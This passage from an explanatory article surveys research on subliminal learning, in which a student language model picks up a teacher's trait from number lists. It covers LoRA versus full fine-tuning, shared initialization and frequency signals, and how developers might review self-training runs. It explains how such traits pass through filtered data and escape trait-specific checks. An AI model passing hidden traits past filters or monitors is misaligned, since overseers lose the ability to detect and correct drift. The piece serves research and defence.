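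Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher in general. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire the trait, since it may acquire other parts of Δ instead.

Experiments confirm that the effect is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some Qwen students named the teacher's favourite less often than the control did. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt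 matched the one used in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt.

Later work contradicts the claim about LoRA. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the effect for LoRA additions of every size and for full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found it under full fine-tuning.

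Tang and colleagues then tested whether teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, because only similar networks would link the same quirks in the numbers to the same trait. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, 19 per cent did so, typically by less than one point. Many of the Pythia students had also trained so long that their general command of language suffered.

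In some models, part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues built lists by drawing numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo family. Statistics on a whole data set might therefore reveal a signal that no single item does, but a checker would have to know what to compare.

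Testing the student for the teacher's trait may also fail, because the trait can appear in the student as a related one, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes an early countermeasure, but it works only if the developer already knows the trait.

Most of these experiments tested a favourite animal that researchers had deliberately given the teacher model, and none followed a self-training loop over many rounds. But transfer is most likely when teacher and student come from the same base model, as they do in such a loop. A developer who restores an early checkpoint and retrains it on the drifted model's output could therefore bring back part of the drift, even if the output is carefully filtered.

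### Reviewing the run

Some developers already review the training process periodically, rather than single items. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes an agent that reads training logs, finds faults, and changes code and settings. The agent handles 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work on training runs. People plan the experiments and make the major decisions at reviews, and the agent continues with limited analysis in between. The report doesn't compare this schedule with more or less frequent reviews.

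Periodic checking is the part of NELL's schedule that transfers best to language models, because nobody has to judge every item. Developers can read a random sample of the model's output from each round, track how varied the output is, and stop the run if quality or variety declines. They need saved checkpoints to return to and human-written text that contains no output from earlier versions of the model.

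Deleting errors one at a time transfers poorly to language models, because deleting an error doesn't change the model's weights and there are too many errors to find them all. Negative labels may work better, since a developer can include them in every later training set, as NELL's team did. Nobody in these studies has tested negative labels over many rounds, with people periodically reviewing a language model's output and an uncorrected copy for comparison.
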